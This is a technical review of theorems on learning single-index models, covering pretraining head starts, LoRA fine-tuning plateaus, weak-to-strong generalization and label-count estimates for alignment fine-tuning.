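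*Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context* (Oko, Song and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for in-context learning, where a transformer is given labelled examples in its prompt and predicts the next label without changing its weights. The transformer is pretrained on many single-index tasks whose hidden directions all lie in the same r-dimensional subspace. One gradient step on the first layer finds the subspace, and an attention layer then learns to fit new tasks within it. The number of prompt examples needed depends on r but not on d, whereas any method that uses only the prompt needs at least on the order of d examples.

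The guarantee is very loose. It requires about r⁴ᴾ examples when the link is a polynomial of degree P, or 280 trillion for r = 8 and P = 4. A small GPT-2 model with 22 million parameters needed far fewer examples in simulations. Its errors were nearly identical in 16, 32 and 64 dimensions with r fixed at 8, and it needed more examples as r rose from 2 to 8. It also needed fewer examples than a kernel method or a two-layer network trained on the prompt alone.

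The theorem assumes about dᵏ⁺¹rᵏ pretraining tasks, each with labeled data. Pretraining of this kind is therefore worthwhile only if many later tasks share the subspace.

### Inputs with a random bias

The large savings from a head start all concern links with k ≥ 3. The exponent is this large only when the inputs are centred exactly where the linear part of the link cancels. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, show that this condition is fragile. They add the same random vector α, with independent standard Gaussian entries, to every input. This shifts the inputs along the hidden direction by b = w\*·α, which is typically about 1 in size, and the link effectively becomes f(z + b).

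For f(z) = z³ − 3z, the linear coefficient is the average slope of the shifted link, which is the average of 3(z + b)² − 3, or 3b². The exponent therefore drops from 3 to 1 whenever b is nonzero. Cornacchia and colleagues prove that the same happens for almost every link that has a bounded slope and is curved somewhere. Tiny linear coefficients are rare, because the probability that the coefficient is smaller than a given λ falls faster than any power of λ as λ shrinks.

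The learner does not know b, because b depends on w\*. Its own shift, w·α, also changes during training, so it is unclear whether plain SGD on the shifted inputs converges to the right direction. The paper's algorithm therefore uses shifted inputs until weak recovery and centred inputs afterwards. When the link is known, the algorithm needs about d(log d)² examples for any link the theorem covers. It succeeds about half the time, because half of random starts have the wrong sign. When the link is unknown, a version with a small ReLU network finds the direction from about d² log d examples.

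A learner that knows α can also subtract it from each input, subtract the mean label from each label, and average the products of the two. For z³ − 3z and b = 1, this average comes within 45 degrees of the hidden direction after about 3.7d examples, or about 15,000 when d = 4,096.

Something similar happens with functions of a few random signs, such as the staircases of Abbe and colleagues. If each sign has its own random bias towards +1 or −1, a two-layer network can learn any such function from about d² examples. Cornacchia and colleagues trained a network in 50 dimensions on

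x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆.

Without a bias, the error fell quickly and then stalled. The plateaus faded as the bias grew.

These results weaken the claim that hard links need pretraining. For z³ − 3z in 4,096 dimensions, the linear signal matches the cubic one once b reaches about 0.11 standard deviations. The texts that developers collect for a particular task are unlikely to be centred more precisely than that. Yao and colleagues assume that hard concepts have k ≥ 3, so they need a reason to expect the cancellation to survive in a real model's vectors. If it does not survive, a head start reduces the number of labels needed by a constant factor rather than a power of d, though that may still be useful.

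This argument has limits. The shift is small only along the hidden direction, since α as a whole is about as long as a typical input. The theorem also requires the shift to be random relative to the target, because for any fixed b, the link (z − b)³ − 3(z − b) still has an exponent of 3. A small shift also leaves only a weak linear signal. For the cubic link, halving b multiplies the number of examples needed by 16, as long as the linear signal is the stronger one.

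### When a better start slows low-rank fine-tuning

The starting-overlap formula assumes that SGD turns the pretrained vector itself. Developers often keep the pretrained weights fixed and train a small correction instead. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the correction to a weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, which contain far fewer numbers than the original. Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier (2026) show in *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* that more pretraining can slow LoRA fine-tuning, even when the old and new tasks share the same hidden direction.

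In their model, the prediction is

σ((μw\* + uω)·x).

The pretrained vector μw\* stays fixed during fine-tuning. It points in the right direction, but its length μ is less than 1. Fine-tuning trains the number u and the unit vector ω to supply the missing (1 − μ)w\*. The vector ω starts at random, so its initial overlap m with w\* is about 1/√d, however good the pretraining was. The theory also starts u at about 1/√d, close to the usual starting value of zero.

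For a linear link, the average squared loss is

(1 − μ)² + u² − 2(1 − μ)um.

Near the start, gradient descent therefore changes u at the rate (1 − μ)m − u and m at the rate (1 − μ)u, up to a common factor. Each quantity grows only through the other, and the factor 1 − μ weakens this coupling as pretraining gets stronger. The term −u shrinks u toward zero, because a correction in a nearly random direction mostly adds error. Both quantities then grow exponentially at the rate (√(1 + 4(1 − μ)²) − 1)/2, and the time to leave the plateau is (log d)/2 divided by this rate.

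| Pretraining strength μ | Starting error | Growth rate | Time on the plateau, relative to μ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 62 |

The strongly pretrained model is slow because it has little error left to correct. It starts with 1% of an untrained model's error but takes 62 times as long to begin reducing it. In simulations with 1,000 dimensions, weakly pretrained models started out worse but reached the optimum first.

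How much this matters depends on how the model is used. With μ = 0.9, the direction is already correct and only the scale of the scores is off by a tenth, so a reward model with this error would still rank every pair of answers correctly. Nwemadji and colleagues also tested a pretrained vector with a random wrong component, whose direction does need correcting, and found the same slowdown.

The sigmoid and the error function behave much like the linear link. So does ReLU, except that weak pretraining, up to about μ = 0.2, speeds it up slightly. Pretraining also clearly helps for links with k ≥ 3. The fixed vector supplies an overlap of μ, so the time on the plateau usually grows only as log d, as it does for k = 2, rather than as a power of d.

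For Hermite links of odd degree 3 or more, however, there is at least one value of μ at which the learner gets stuck. With z³ − 3z, the coupling between u and m is proportional to

μ(1 − μ)(5μ³ + 5μ² + μ − 1),

which is zero at μ ≈ 0.32. At that point, the pull from the labels exactly cancels the push from the size of the model's own predictions. In a simulation at μ = 0.325, the overlap m was still only about 0.04 after 250,000 steps. Even degrees are less regular: degrees 2 and 6 have no such point, while degree 10 has two.

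### Squaring the labels

As a remedy, Nwemadji and colleagues propose training on the squared labels until m is large, then switching back to the original labels. At μ = 0.325, the learner left the plateau within 20,000 steps on squared labels. After the switch at about 85,000 steps, it went through another long plateau before converging. For the linear link and the error function, squaring the labels reverses the earlier pattern, so stronger pretraining shortens the plateau.

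The linear case shows why this works. A linear score cannot fit z², and its best prediction, apart from a constant, is zero. Training therefore moves ω to cancel the fixed vector μw\*, which aligns ω with w\* up to sign. A larger μ leaves more to cancel. In this case the squared labels do not affect the gradient on average, so the learner only recovers the pretrained direction, and starting ω along the fixed vector would make that search unnecessary. With other links, the squared labels can carry information of their own, as they did for the learners that transform labels.

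The slowdown also depends on the loss. With the correlation loss and a linear link, the average loss is 1 − μ − um, so the gradient does not depend on μ and stronger pretraining causes no slowdown. The gradient of the logistic loss, which is standard for preference data, shrinks as the predictions approach the labels, as it does with the squared loss. A similar slowdown is therefore plausible, but the paper does not analyse it. The scale of the starting weights can matter too. In a simplified linear network, *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that a smaller initial weight scale in the earlier layers lets fine-tuning both reuse and refine pretrained features.

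### Experiments with vision transformers

To see whether the effect occurs outside the model, Nwemadji and colleagues pretrained small vision transformers and saved copies during training. They then froze each copy and trained LoRA corrections and a new output layer on a second task. They used two pairs of tasks, handwritten letters (EMNIST) followed by pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), and photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) followed by house numbers (SVHN).

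| Tasks | Saved copy | Accuracy on the first task | Accuracy on the second task after 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to clothing | 2 | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| Letters to clothing | 5 | 91.1% | 80.2% |
| Letters to clothing | 100 | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| Objects to house numbers | 50 | 73.1% | 40.3% |
| Objects to house numbers | 100 | 75.3% | 37.5% |
| Objects to house numbers | 200 | 76.0% | 35.6% |

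In both cases, the copy that did best on the first task did worst on the second. The differences are larger than the variation between runs, which was at most 0.4 percentage points for clothing and 1.7 for house numbers after 100 epochs.

However, these results are only loosely connected to the theory. The theorem concerns two tasks with the same hidden direction, while letters and clothing have little in common. A longer-trained network may have discarded features that the second task needed, which would lower its accuracy without any plateau. The theorem also predicts slower learning with the same end point, whereas the table shows accuracy after a fixed number of epochs. Between epochs 20 and 100, the gap between the best and the worst copy stayed at about 2.7 points for clothing and grew from 3.4 to 4.7 points for house numbers, so the longest-trained copies were not catching up. Nwemadji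 and colleagues connect their result to reports that overtrained language models are harder to fine-tune, but discarded features could also explain those reports.

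## Theorems on learning from a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a stronger model, trained only on a weaker model's labels, becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), after fine-tuning GPT-4-level models on labels from GPT-2-level models. The weaker model stands in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. Nobody would have the correct answers to the hardest questions such a system could face, so nobody could measure how far it had surpassed its supervisors. In the experiments, the researchers have the correct answers and can score both models.

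The earlier results on tilted rules make such a gain look unlikely, because more labels only bring a student closer to its supervisor. The student can become more accurate than its supervisor only if something stops it from copying the supervisor exactly.

### A student that starts near the target

Yao and colleagues study a pretrained student. The supervisor is a fixed direction v that labels each input x with f(v·x), without noise. Its overlap with the true direction w\* is at least a positive constant γ. The student uses one-pass SGD on the sphere with the squared loss. As in the model of Jones-McCormick and colleagues, it starts from a PCA estimate of the direction in which the inputs vary most. It chooses the sign of this estimate that better fits the supervisor's labels.

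Yao and colleagues make three main assumptions:

- The link has an information exponent of at least 3, and its first three derivatives are bounded.
- The number of weak labels is proportional to d.
- Replacing the correct labels with the supervisor's changes the average gradient by at most φ, a constant that does not grow with d.

Under the first two assumptions, a student that starts at random fails even with correct labels, because it has too few of them to meet the lower bound of about d² examples from Jones-McCormick and colleagues. The supervisor has a fixed positive overlap and therefore beats the student. When k is 3 and there are 4,096 dimensions, the student's failure no longer follows if it has well over 17 million labels.

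A student that starts close to w\* is in a different position, because the average loss on correct labels is bowl-shaped there. Let r be the straight-line distance from w to w\*, and let the pull be the dot product of the average downhill gradient with w\* − w. Inside a region around w\*, training on the supervisor's labels gives

pull ≥ μr² − φr,

where μ measures the curvature of the bowl. The pull towards the target is certain to beat the supervisor's bias as long as r is larger than φ/μ. Closer in, the bias can win.

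The main theorem turns this into a bound on the error. If the step size is δ/d and the student has used T labels, the expected squared distance to w\* is at most

A·R² + (1 − A)·(7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²), with A = (1 − δμ/d)ᵀ,

plus a term that vanishes as d grows. R is the radius of the region, and G is a constant that measures the size of the gradients. As training goes on, A shrinks and the bound approaches a floor. Smaller steps lower the first part of the floor, but only a better supervisor lowers the second.

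### Does the bound prove a gain?

The student can represent the supervisor exactly, by setting w = v. The loss on the supervisor's labels is then zero, and so is the average gradient. If the supervisor lies inside the region at distance r_s from the target, putting w = v into the inequality gives

0 ≥ μr_s² − φr_s, and therefore r_s ≤ φ/μ.

The floor contains the term 2φ²/μ², which is then at least 2r_s², so the bound on the student's squared distance from the target is always at least twice the supervisor's squared distance. The bound proves that the student stays near the target, but it cannot prove that the student ends up closer than the supervisor.

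The one remaining possibility is that the supervisor lies outside the region and the student stays inside, which would put the student closer to the target. Yao and colleagues suggest that the gain arises this way. This cannot happen with round inputs, because the loss on the supervisor's labels then falls steadily all the way to v, so the student would leave the region, which contradicts the theorem. With stretched inputs, it would require a second minimum of that loss near w\*, and the paper does not exhibit one.

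The guaranteed region is also very small. Yao and colleagues compute its radius for three links: 6.1 degrees for a smoothed ReLU, 2.7 degrees for a smoothed leaky ReLU with its linear part removed, and 0.6 degrees for the hyperbolic tangent with its linear part removed. Only the last has k ≥ 3. The ReLU has k = 1, and the leaky ReLU has k = 2 because it still curves upwards on average. The theorem also requires φ ≤ μR/2, so in the tanh example a supervisor inside the region must be within about 0.3 degrees of the target. At the largest step size the theorem allows in that example, the student needs about 340 million labels per dimension before A falls to about a third. Yao and colleagues stress that these are worst-case figures, and they consider it most important that the radius does not shrink as d grows.

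They also report that the region is much wider in practice, up to about 50 degrees. This figure comes from a simulation that set the overlap between the stretched direction and the target to 0.65, an angle of 49.5 degrees. Simulated pretraining then settled between 49.4 and 55.1 degrees from the target. The 50-degree figure therefore mostly reflects the chosen overlap and doesn't show where the region ends. In all three settings, the measured pull towards the target was smaller than φ, for example 0.185 against 0.218. The student may still improve, because the bias need not point straight away from the target, but these measurements aren't enough to guarantee it. The link in this simulation, 2tanh³(z), is also increasing, so its exponent is 1.

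### Passing the target on the way to the supervisor

Students in the simulations did beat their supervisor, and a short calculation suggests why. With round inputs, the average gradient turns the student along the shortest arc from its start w₀ to v. Suppose that w₀ and v have overlaps m0 and γ with the target, and that their errors are unrelated, meaning perpendicular to each other. The arc then passes closer to w\* than the supervisor is, much as the average of two independent estimates beats either one. The largest overlap along the way is

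√[(m0² + γ² − 2m0²γ²) / (1 − m0²γ²)].

For a supervisor with an overlap of 0.5, which is 60 degrees from the target, this gives:

| Starting overlap m0 | Angle at the start | Smallest angle on the way | Angle after unlimited training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.3° | 59.6° | 60° |
| 0.4 | 66.4° | 54.1° | 60° |
| 0.7 | 45.6° | 41.3° | 60° |
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 25.0° | 60° |

Yao and colleagues simulated these four starts in 200 dimensions with the link z³ − 3z and the same supervisor overlap, but with strongly stretched inputs. Starting from an alignment of 0.1, the student did not beat the supervisor within 2,000 steps. From 0.7 and 0.9, its error fell quickly, levelled off and then rose slowly back towards the supervisor's. These two runs match the pattern in the table, but both students were already closer to the target than the supervisor before fine-tuning. A second simulation is better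 evidence, because a student with an alignment of 0.4 started out worse than the supervisor and finished better, provided the learning rate was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³.

More generally, the student beats the supervisor somewhere along the arc if

w₀·w\* > (w₀·v)(v·w\*).

The start must contain information about the target that the supervisor lacks. A random start contains almost none: with m0 = 1/64, the best overlap during training is 0.5001 instead of 0.5. A worthwhile gain in the single-index model therefore needs a head start. Training must also be stopped in time, which is hard to do without correct labels to check against.

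### A student that knows the right subspace

Awano and Suzuki assume a weaker kind of prior knowledge. Their reward combines several tasks, and the student has learned in pretraining which s-dimensional subspace contains the hidden direction of each task. The supervisor is a small network specialised in one target task. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the student needs about s^(3/2) weak labels to find the target direction, regardless of the input dimension d. For s = 64, this is 512 labels.

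The result depends on three assumptions. The first is that nearly all the inputs lie in the target task's subspace, because the student generates them and learned during pretraining what such inputs look like. This makes the problem s-dimensional, so the usual requirement of at least d examples does not apply.

Second, the link is an even polynomial with k above 2, and the student clips the supervisor's real-valued output y to a small range, then transforms it into y·eʸ. This lowers the exponent to 2, so the overlap grows exponentially from about 1/√s. The transformation would not lower the exponent if the labels took only two values.

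Third, the supervisor is already very accurate. Its error and the share of inputs outside the subspace must both be at most about 1/√s, or 0.125 for s = 64.

Ordinary training with an exponent of 2 would need only about s labels. The extra factor of √s comes from the few inputs outside the subspace, each of which can move the guess in the wrong direction by a fixed amount. To allow for these rare jumps, the proof uses steps of size s^(−3/2) instead of 1/s.

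The theorem does not show that the student becomes better than the supervisor at the target task, because the guaranteed shortfall of the student's overlap from 1 is never smaller than the supervisor's. Awano and Suzuki count the student as stronger because it learns the target task and keeps its other abilities, which the specialised supervisor lacks. The student can learn from only 512 labels because the search was already done in training the supervisor. For k = 4, d = 4,096 and s = 64, their algorithm for training the supervisor takes about a billion correct labels, even though it also uses the subspace.

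The other half of the paper concerns forgetting. Inputs from the target subspace barely affect neurons that point elsewhere, so the features of other tasks survive, provided those tasks have more neurons than the target task or less weight in the reward. Awano and Suzuki compare this with ordinary fine-tuning, which uses correct labels, random inputs from all d dimensions and no transformation. In ordinary fine-tuning, a neuron's pull towards the target direction is proportional to the (k − 1)th power of its overlap with that direction. Neurons used for a related task start with a larger overlap than those intended to learn the target, so they turn towards the target first and lose their own feature.

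The simulation uses d = 1,024, s = 128, k = 4, and two tasks whose directions have a cosine of 0.3. The other task's neurons therefore start with an overlap of about 0.3 with the target direction, compared with 0.09 for a typical target neuron. The cube of this ratio is about 39, which more than offsets the eightfold weaker gradient these neurons receive because their group is larger. After 20 million steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the target neurons had not converged, while neurons of the other task had reached an overlap of about 0.8 with the wrong direction. With weak labels, 10,000 steps brought the well-placed target neurons to about 0.95 and left the other task's neurons intact.

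The two procedures in this comparison differ in their inputs and transformation as well as their labels, so the comparison does not show that weak labels are better than correct ones. Nothing in the argument suggests that correct labels would do worse under the same conditions. The weak supervisor is useful because it can easily label any input the student chooses. The theorem covers only the hidden directions. Awano and Suzuki point out that fitting the output layer to the weak labels in the standard way would push the output weights of the other tasks to zero, so whether the whole model keeps its abilities remains open.

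### Too few labels to copy the supervisor

Several theorems show a gain without pretraining. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) covers the simplest case, in which the supervisor and student are linear models of the same size. The supervisor fits n noisy ground-truth labels, and the student fits the supervisor's real-valued scores on m new inputs. Each has fewer labels than dimensions, so many weight vectors fit perfectly, and each model uses the shortest one.

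The student's weight vector is then the projection of the supervisor's weight vector onto the span of the m inputs. Once m reaches d, the inputs span the whole space and the student copies the supervisor exactly. When m is less than d, the student loses part of the supervisor's signal along with part of its error.

If the inputs have the same variance in every direction, the projection keeps a share m/d of everything. The student's average error works out to

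(m/d)·(supervisor's error) + (1 − m/d)·(error of always predicting zero),

which is lower than the supervisor's only if the supervisor is worse than useless. When the variances differ, the projection favours directions of high variance. There is a gain if the signal stands out more clearly from the supervisor's error in those directions.

Zeinalpour and Najafi work this out for variances that fall as a power of the direction's rank i. Their simulations used 400 dimensions and 200 correct labels for the supervisor:

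| Variance of direction i | Noise in the correct labels (variance) | Weak labels with which the student beats the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| i^(−1.8) | 0.5 | 18 or more, but below 400 |
| i^(−1.8) | 2 | any number below 400 |
| i^(−2.2) | 0.5 | 39 or more, but below 400 |
| i^(−2.2) | 2 | 1 or 2, or 30 or more, but below 400 |

When the supervisor has little noise, an intermediate number of labels is best. With very few labels, the student misses the signal, and as the number approaches 400, its gain over the supervisor shrinks to zero. When the supervisor is noisy, the student can beat it with only one or two labels because it inherits so little of the supervisor's error.

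More weak labels can sometimes help. Zeinalpour and Najafi also study networks with random, untrained features in which the student is wider than the supervisor. If the student's width is what keeps it from copying the supervisor, the width has to lie in an intermediate range, and more weak labels help only once there are enough of them. If the width and the number of labels both exceed the dimension, the student again copies the supervisor exactly.

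### Stopping before the errors arrive

Training time can have the same effect as a shortage of labels. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study two-layer networks with a fixed, random first layer and trained output weights. The supervisor fits the truth as well as its limited width allows. The student is infinitely wide, starts at zero and is trained by gradient flow on the supervisor's predictions, with unlimited inputs.

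Such a student learns the low-degree parts of a function before the high-degree ones. With ReLU units, learning the polynomial part of degree j takes about dʲ⁺¹ time. If the true function has degree 2 and the supervisor has d³ neurons, the supervisor approximates the true function well, and much of its error lies in parts of degree 4 and above. A student that stops training after learning the degree-2 part therefore learns the true function but picks up little of the supervisor's error.

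At the best stopping time, the student's error is proportional to the square of the supervisor's. With d = 100 and a million neurons, the supervisor's error is of order 1/100 and the student's is of order 1/10,000. A general lower bound shows that no stopping time can do better than the square. If training continues indefinitely, the student's error rises back to the supervisor's.

If the target function has parts of several degrees, one stopping time may not suit them all. In one example with a small part of degree 4, the supervisor's error is of order d⁻³ and the best student's is of order d⁻⁵, instead of the d⁻⁶ that squaring the supervisor's error would give. If the supervisor is too narrow to represent part of the target, the student cannot recover that part. When that part accounts for most of the supervisor's error, the student improves on the supervisor by at most a constant factor.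 These results assume, without proof, that the formulas describe real networks accurately, although simulations in 8 to 28 dimensions agree with them.

A student that learns its own features can sometimes learn a signal that its supervisor cannot represent. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves a case of this in which each input consists of three patches, one of them noise. The other two contain an easy signal, a hard signal or one of each. The supervisor is linear and does no better than chance on inputs that have only the hard signal. The student is a ReLU network with random starting weights. When an input has both signals, the supervisor can label it correctly using the easy one, and the student can learn the hard signal from such examples. The theorem therefore requires inputs with both signals to be considerably more common than inputs with only the hard one.

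Oh and colleagues find that when data are scarce, the student fits every label from the weak supervisor, including the wrong ones. Its test error is still near-optimal if the dataset is not too small, but otherwise the memorised errors harm its predictions. When data are abundant, the test error approaches zero early in training, while the student still disagrees with a noticeable share of the supervisor's labels. In their experiments, training until the student agreed with all the labels raised the test error back to about the supervisor's level.

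### Why accuracy is a poor guide to a supervisor's value

If a student copies only some of a supervisor's errors, the most accurate supervisor need not be the most useful one. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this exact for squared loss and students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, such as a linear layer on frozen vectors. In the simplest case, the student learns the best approximation to the supervisor's labels among the functions it can represent. Its gain over the supervisor is then

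(the part of the supervisor's squared error that the student cannot represent) − (the part of the truth that the student cannot represent, squared).

The student removes the first part of the supervisor's error and keeps the rest. In one example, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, in two different worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A fully trained student that can represent both the supervisor and the truth does not improve on the supervisor, as with the single-index student that converges to v.

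Unlabelled data is not enough to determine which supervisor to trust. Li and Cai construct two cases with the same inputs and the same labels from each of two supervisors. Training on the first supervisor's labels raises the squared error by 1 in one case and lowers it by 3 in the other, and the best way to weight the two supervisors also changes. A few correct labels are enough to distinguish the cases, which is impossible from the supervisors' agreement or disagreement alone. The number of correct labels needed to choose the weights depends on how many independent differences between the students trained on each supervisor's labels remain unresolved. With five supervisors there are at most four such differences, even if the student's vectors have 4,096 entries. The result does not cover fine-tuning the whole network, where the student's response to the labels is no longer linear.

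### Is pretraining necessary?

Yao and colleagues conclude that pretraining is necessary for weak-to-strong generalization in language models. They support this with an experiment on checkpoints saved while pretraining two models. They regard the theoretical results without pretraining as proofs only that a gain is possible under special conditions. Zeinalpour and Najafi treat a pretrained start as one of several sources of gain.

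The theorems are consistent because their students have different tasks and different amounts of data. The random-start failure in the single-index model assumes k ≥ 3 and only order d labels. Oliveira and Paquette's student has unlimited inputs, and with fixed features it would need roughly d² of them to learn a degree-2 target, or 17 million in 4,096 dimensions. Zeinalpour and Najafi's student succeeds with fewer than d labels, but its target is linear, so its training has no search phase.

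All these students need something that separates the true function from the supervisor's errors. A pretrained start can do this. A bias toward simple functions or high-variance directions can too, if the true function is simple or depends on those directions. But when the student is a linear layer trained on a language model's frozen vectors, pretraining determines which directions have high variance. So even the gain that Zeinalpour and Najafi derive without a pretrained start may depend on pretraining in practice.

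## What the theorems predict for alignment fine-tuning

The theorems so far mostly treat dimension, starting overlap, exponent and label noise separately. A developer about to fine-tune a model faces all of them at once. For two-valued labels with random flips, they combine into

labels ≈ C·D·m0^(−2(k−2)) / (1 − 2η)² for k ≥ 3,

labels ≈ C·D / (1 − 2η)² for k = 1.

The constant C depends on the link function and on how the learner chooses its steps. No single theorem covers all these factors, so this reference combines them in its own calculation. The result is an estimate of how the number of labels scales, not a guarantee.

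### Why the two factors multiply

Random flips multiply the pull by 1 − 2η at every overlap, so the pull is (1 − 2η)mᵏ⁻¹, leaving out constants. The motion in other directions costs about γ²Dm per example. The largest safe step is therefore γ ≈ (1 − 2η)mᵏ⁻²/D, and each example raises the overlap by the step times the pull:

(1 − 2η)²·m²ᵏ⁻³/D.

Dividing m0 by this rate gives the number of examples needed for the first doubling, D·m0^(−2(k−2))/(1 − 2η)², which dominates the total for k ≥ 3. The factors multiply because the flip rate and the starting point do not affect each other. Noisy labels do require smaller steps, and when 30% of labels are flipped, the largest safe step is 40% of its usual size.

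With C = 1, the estimate gives:

| D | Starting overlap m0 | k = 1, 30% flips | k = 3, no flips | k = 3, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1/64 (random start) | 26,000 | 17 million | 105 million |
| 4,096 | 0.5 | 26,000 | 16,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 (random start) | 625 | 10,000 | 63,000 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 625 | 400 | 2,500 |

Flipping 30% of the labels multiplies the requirement by 6.25. In the last column, the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 42,000, and in the top row, reducing k from 3 to 1 divides the requirement by 4,096. An error in D, m0 or k would distort the estimate much more than an error in the label noise rate, although developers worry most about label noise.

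### Measuring the effective dimension

Anyone with a trained reward model can estimate D by dividing the total variance of the vectors by their variance along the learned final vector. Researchers more often report the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal axes. The two numbers agree only if the variance along the hidden direction is Σλᵢ²/Σλᵢ, an average weighted towards the high-variance axes. A direction chosen at random typically has the unweighted average variance, which makes D about equal to d however unevenly the variance is spread across the axes. A low participation ratio therefore reduces the number of labels needed only if the quality that labellers judge is one of the things that vary most between texts.

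*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measures the participation ratio in a small transformer with 768-dimensional vectors. Averaged over the first five layers, the ratio was between 98 and 107 in the training runs that converged. It was only 30 to 46 in the excluded runs, so a low value can also mean that a model has failed to learn much. The measured ratio also depends on the number of texts, because the vectors from N texts can vary in at most N − 1 directions, as *Intention Collapse* (2026) points out. Even vectors that vary equally in all 4,096 dimensions would have a participation ratio of about 190 when measured on 200 texts. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses a related measure, based on entropy, at the last token, where reward models usually compute their score.

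Learning curves give more direct evidence. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a frozen model's vectors, on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations. The probes had to recognise high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or replies that follow the user's instruction. On the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the median number of conversations needed for half the achievable gain was 22 for high stakes, 22 for harm and 164 for instruction following. With 80 conversations, the high-stakes and harm probes were within a few hundredths of their best score.

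With round inputs in 4,096 dimensions, averaging yx over 80 correct labels would give an accuracy of only about 54%, so D must be in the tens or hundreds for concepts like these. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) gives similar evidence for environmental, social and governance topics. In seven of twelve combinations of model and topic, a probe trained on 100 labels was as accurate as a concept vector trained on 1,000. But synthetic examples written to contrast two classes are probably easier to tell apart than two plausible answers to the same question, so D could be larger for preference data.

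### Measuring the other inputs

The starting overlap is harder to define for a real model. If developers freeze the network and train a new final vector from a random start, m0 is about 1/√D, and pretraining helps only through D. A larger overlap has to come from an earlier reward model or from a direction extracted from the model's own activations. If the inputs are round and the true label is the sign of w\*·x, m0 can be calculated from the direction's accuracy before training, because a direction θ degrees from w\* gives the wrong label for a fraction θ/180 of the answers. An accuracy of 60% means m0 = 0.31, and 67% means 0.5. A random start in 4,096 dimensions is right 50.5% of the time, and it would take roughly 40,000 correct labels to distinguish that accuracy from guessing.

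Yao and colleagues propose linear-probe accuracy as an indicator of how well pretraining has prepared a model. Across checkpoints of the Pythia model, it accounts for about 90% of the variation in how well the model learns harmlessness from weak labels, and it predicts this better than pretraining loss does. Some of this correlation is automatic, because probe accuracy and the learning outcome are both accuracies of linear classifiers on the model's vectors. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) also finds that pretrained models already encode preference information, and uses probes to label more data for fine-tuning. These results show that a good direction exists, but they don't show that training starts near it.

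To measure k, developers can fit a direction, standardise the projection z and average y·z. If the result is clearly different from zero, k is 1. A successful linear probe is also evidence for k = 1, because on round inputs a linear probe learns nothing when k is 2 or more. Checkervarty's probes, which are nearly linear, reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on all three concepts when trained on the evaluation data. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. This evidence is selective, though, because concepts that linear probes can't detect are less likely to appear in papers about linear probes.

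An exponent of 3 is especially unlikely for accept-or-reject labels. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* notes that, apart from finely tuned constructions, the generative exponent is 2 for even links and 1 for all others. For two-valued labels k equals the generative exponent, so k should typically be 1 or 2. If labellers accept an answer whenever z³ − 3z is positive, for example, the label switches at z = 0 and at |z| ≈ 1.73. Its linear coefficient is −0.44, so k is 1. It would be 3 only if the outer switch came at |z| ≈ 1.18. The table's k = 3 columns therefore describe a worst case rather than a typical one.

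The flip rate is the easiest input to measure. If two labellers each make random errors at rate η, they agree on a share a = 1 − 2η(1 − η) of the answers. The noise factor is then 1/(2a − 1), which is 2.5 when they agree 70% of the time. This method can't detect errors that both labellers share.

For k = 1, C is about 1.6 if the learner averages yx over correct accept-or-reject labels and stops at 45 degrees from the hidden direction. For z³ − 3z, the runs by Ben Arous and colleagues left the plateau within 10d² examples, so C was at most about 10. A developer cannot estimate C and D separately from one learning curve on a real model, but for k = 1 needs only the product C·D to extrapolate.

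### Predictions that do not need the constants

More labels make up for random errors. Learning curves at different flip rates η should overlap when plotted against n(1 − 2η)² instead of the number of labels n. This assumes that the model does not train long enough to memorise the flipped labels.

More labels do not make up for systematic errors. As the dataset grows, a model trained to convergence should agree more and more with its supervisor while its accuracy on correct labels levels off.

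Training should plateau only where k exceeds 1, so a linear score trained on accept-or-reject labels should start improving with the first examples. The cleanest test is to train only the final vector on frozen representations, because Nwemadji and colleagues showed that low-rank fine-tuning can stall even with a linear link.

For k ≥ 3, a fixed number of labels implies a threshold in pretraining quality. With k = 3 and n labels, the learner leaves the plateau only if m0 is at least about √(D/n)/(1 − 2η). For D = 4,096, 100,000 labels and 30% flips, that is 0.51. A slight increase in m0 around this threshold would turn failure into success, whereas for k = 1 the improvement should be gradual. However, a sudden jump between checkpoints would not prove that k is 3, because PCA has its own detection threshold, which would produce a jump for any k.

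A small number of trusted labels should help most with choices that the other labels leave unresolved or get wrong. The simplest is the sign, because PCA finds an axis but not which end of it is right. If the PCA axis has an overlap of 0.5 with the hidden direction, about 23 correct labels identify the correct end with 95% confidence, in any dimension. Trusted labels can also decide between a few candidate directions, such as one that rewards length and one that does not. They have little effect when mixed into a large flawed dataset. If 95% of the labels follow a rule tilted 18 degrees from the hidden direction and 5% are correct, the average of yx still points 17 degrees away from it.

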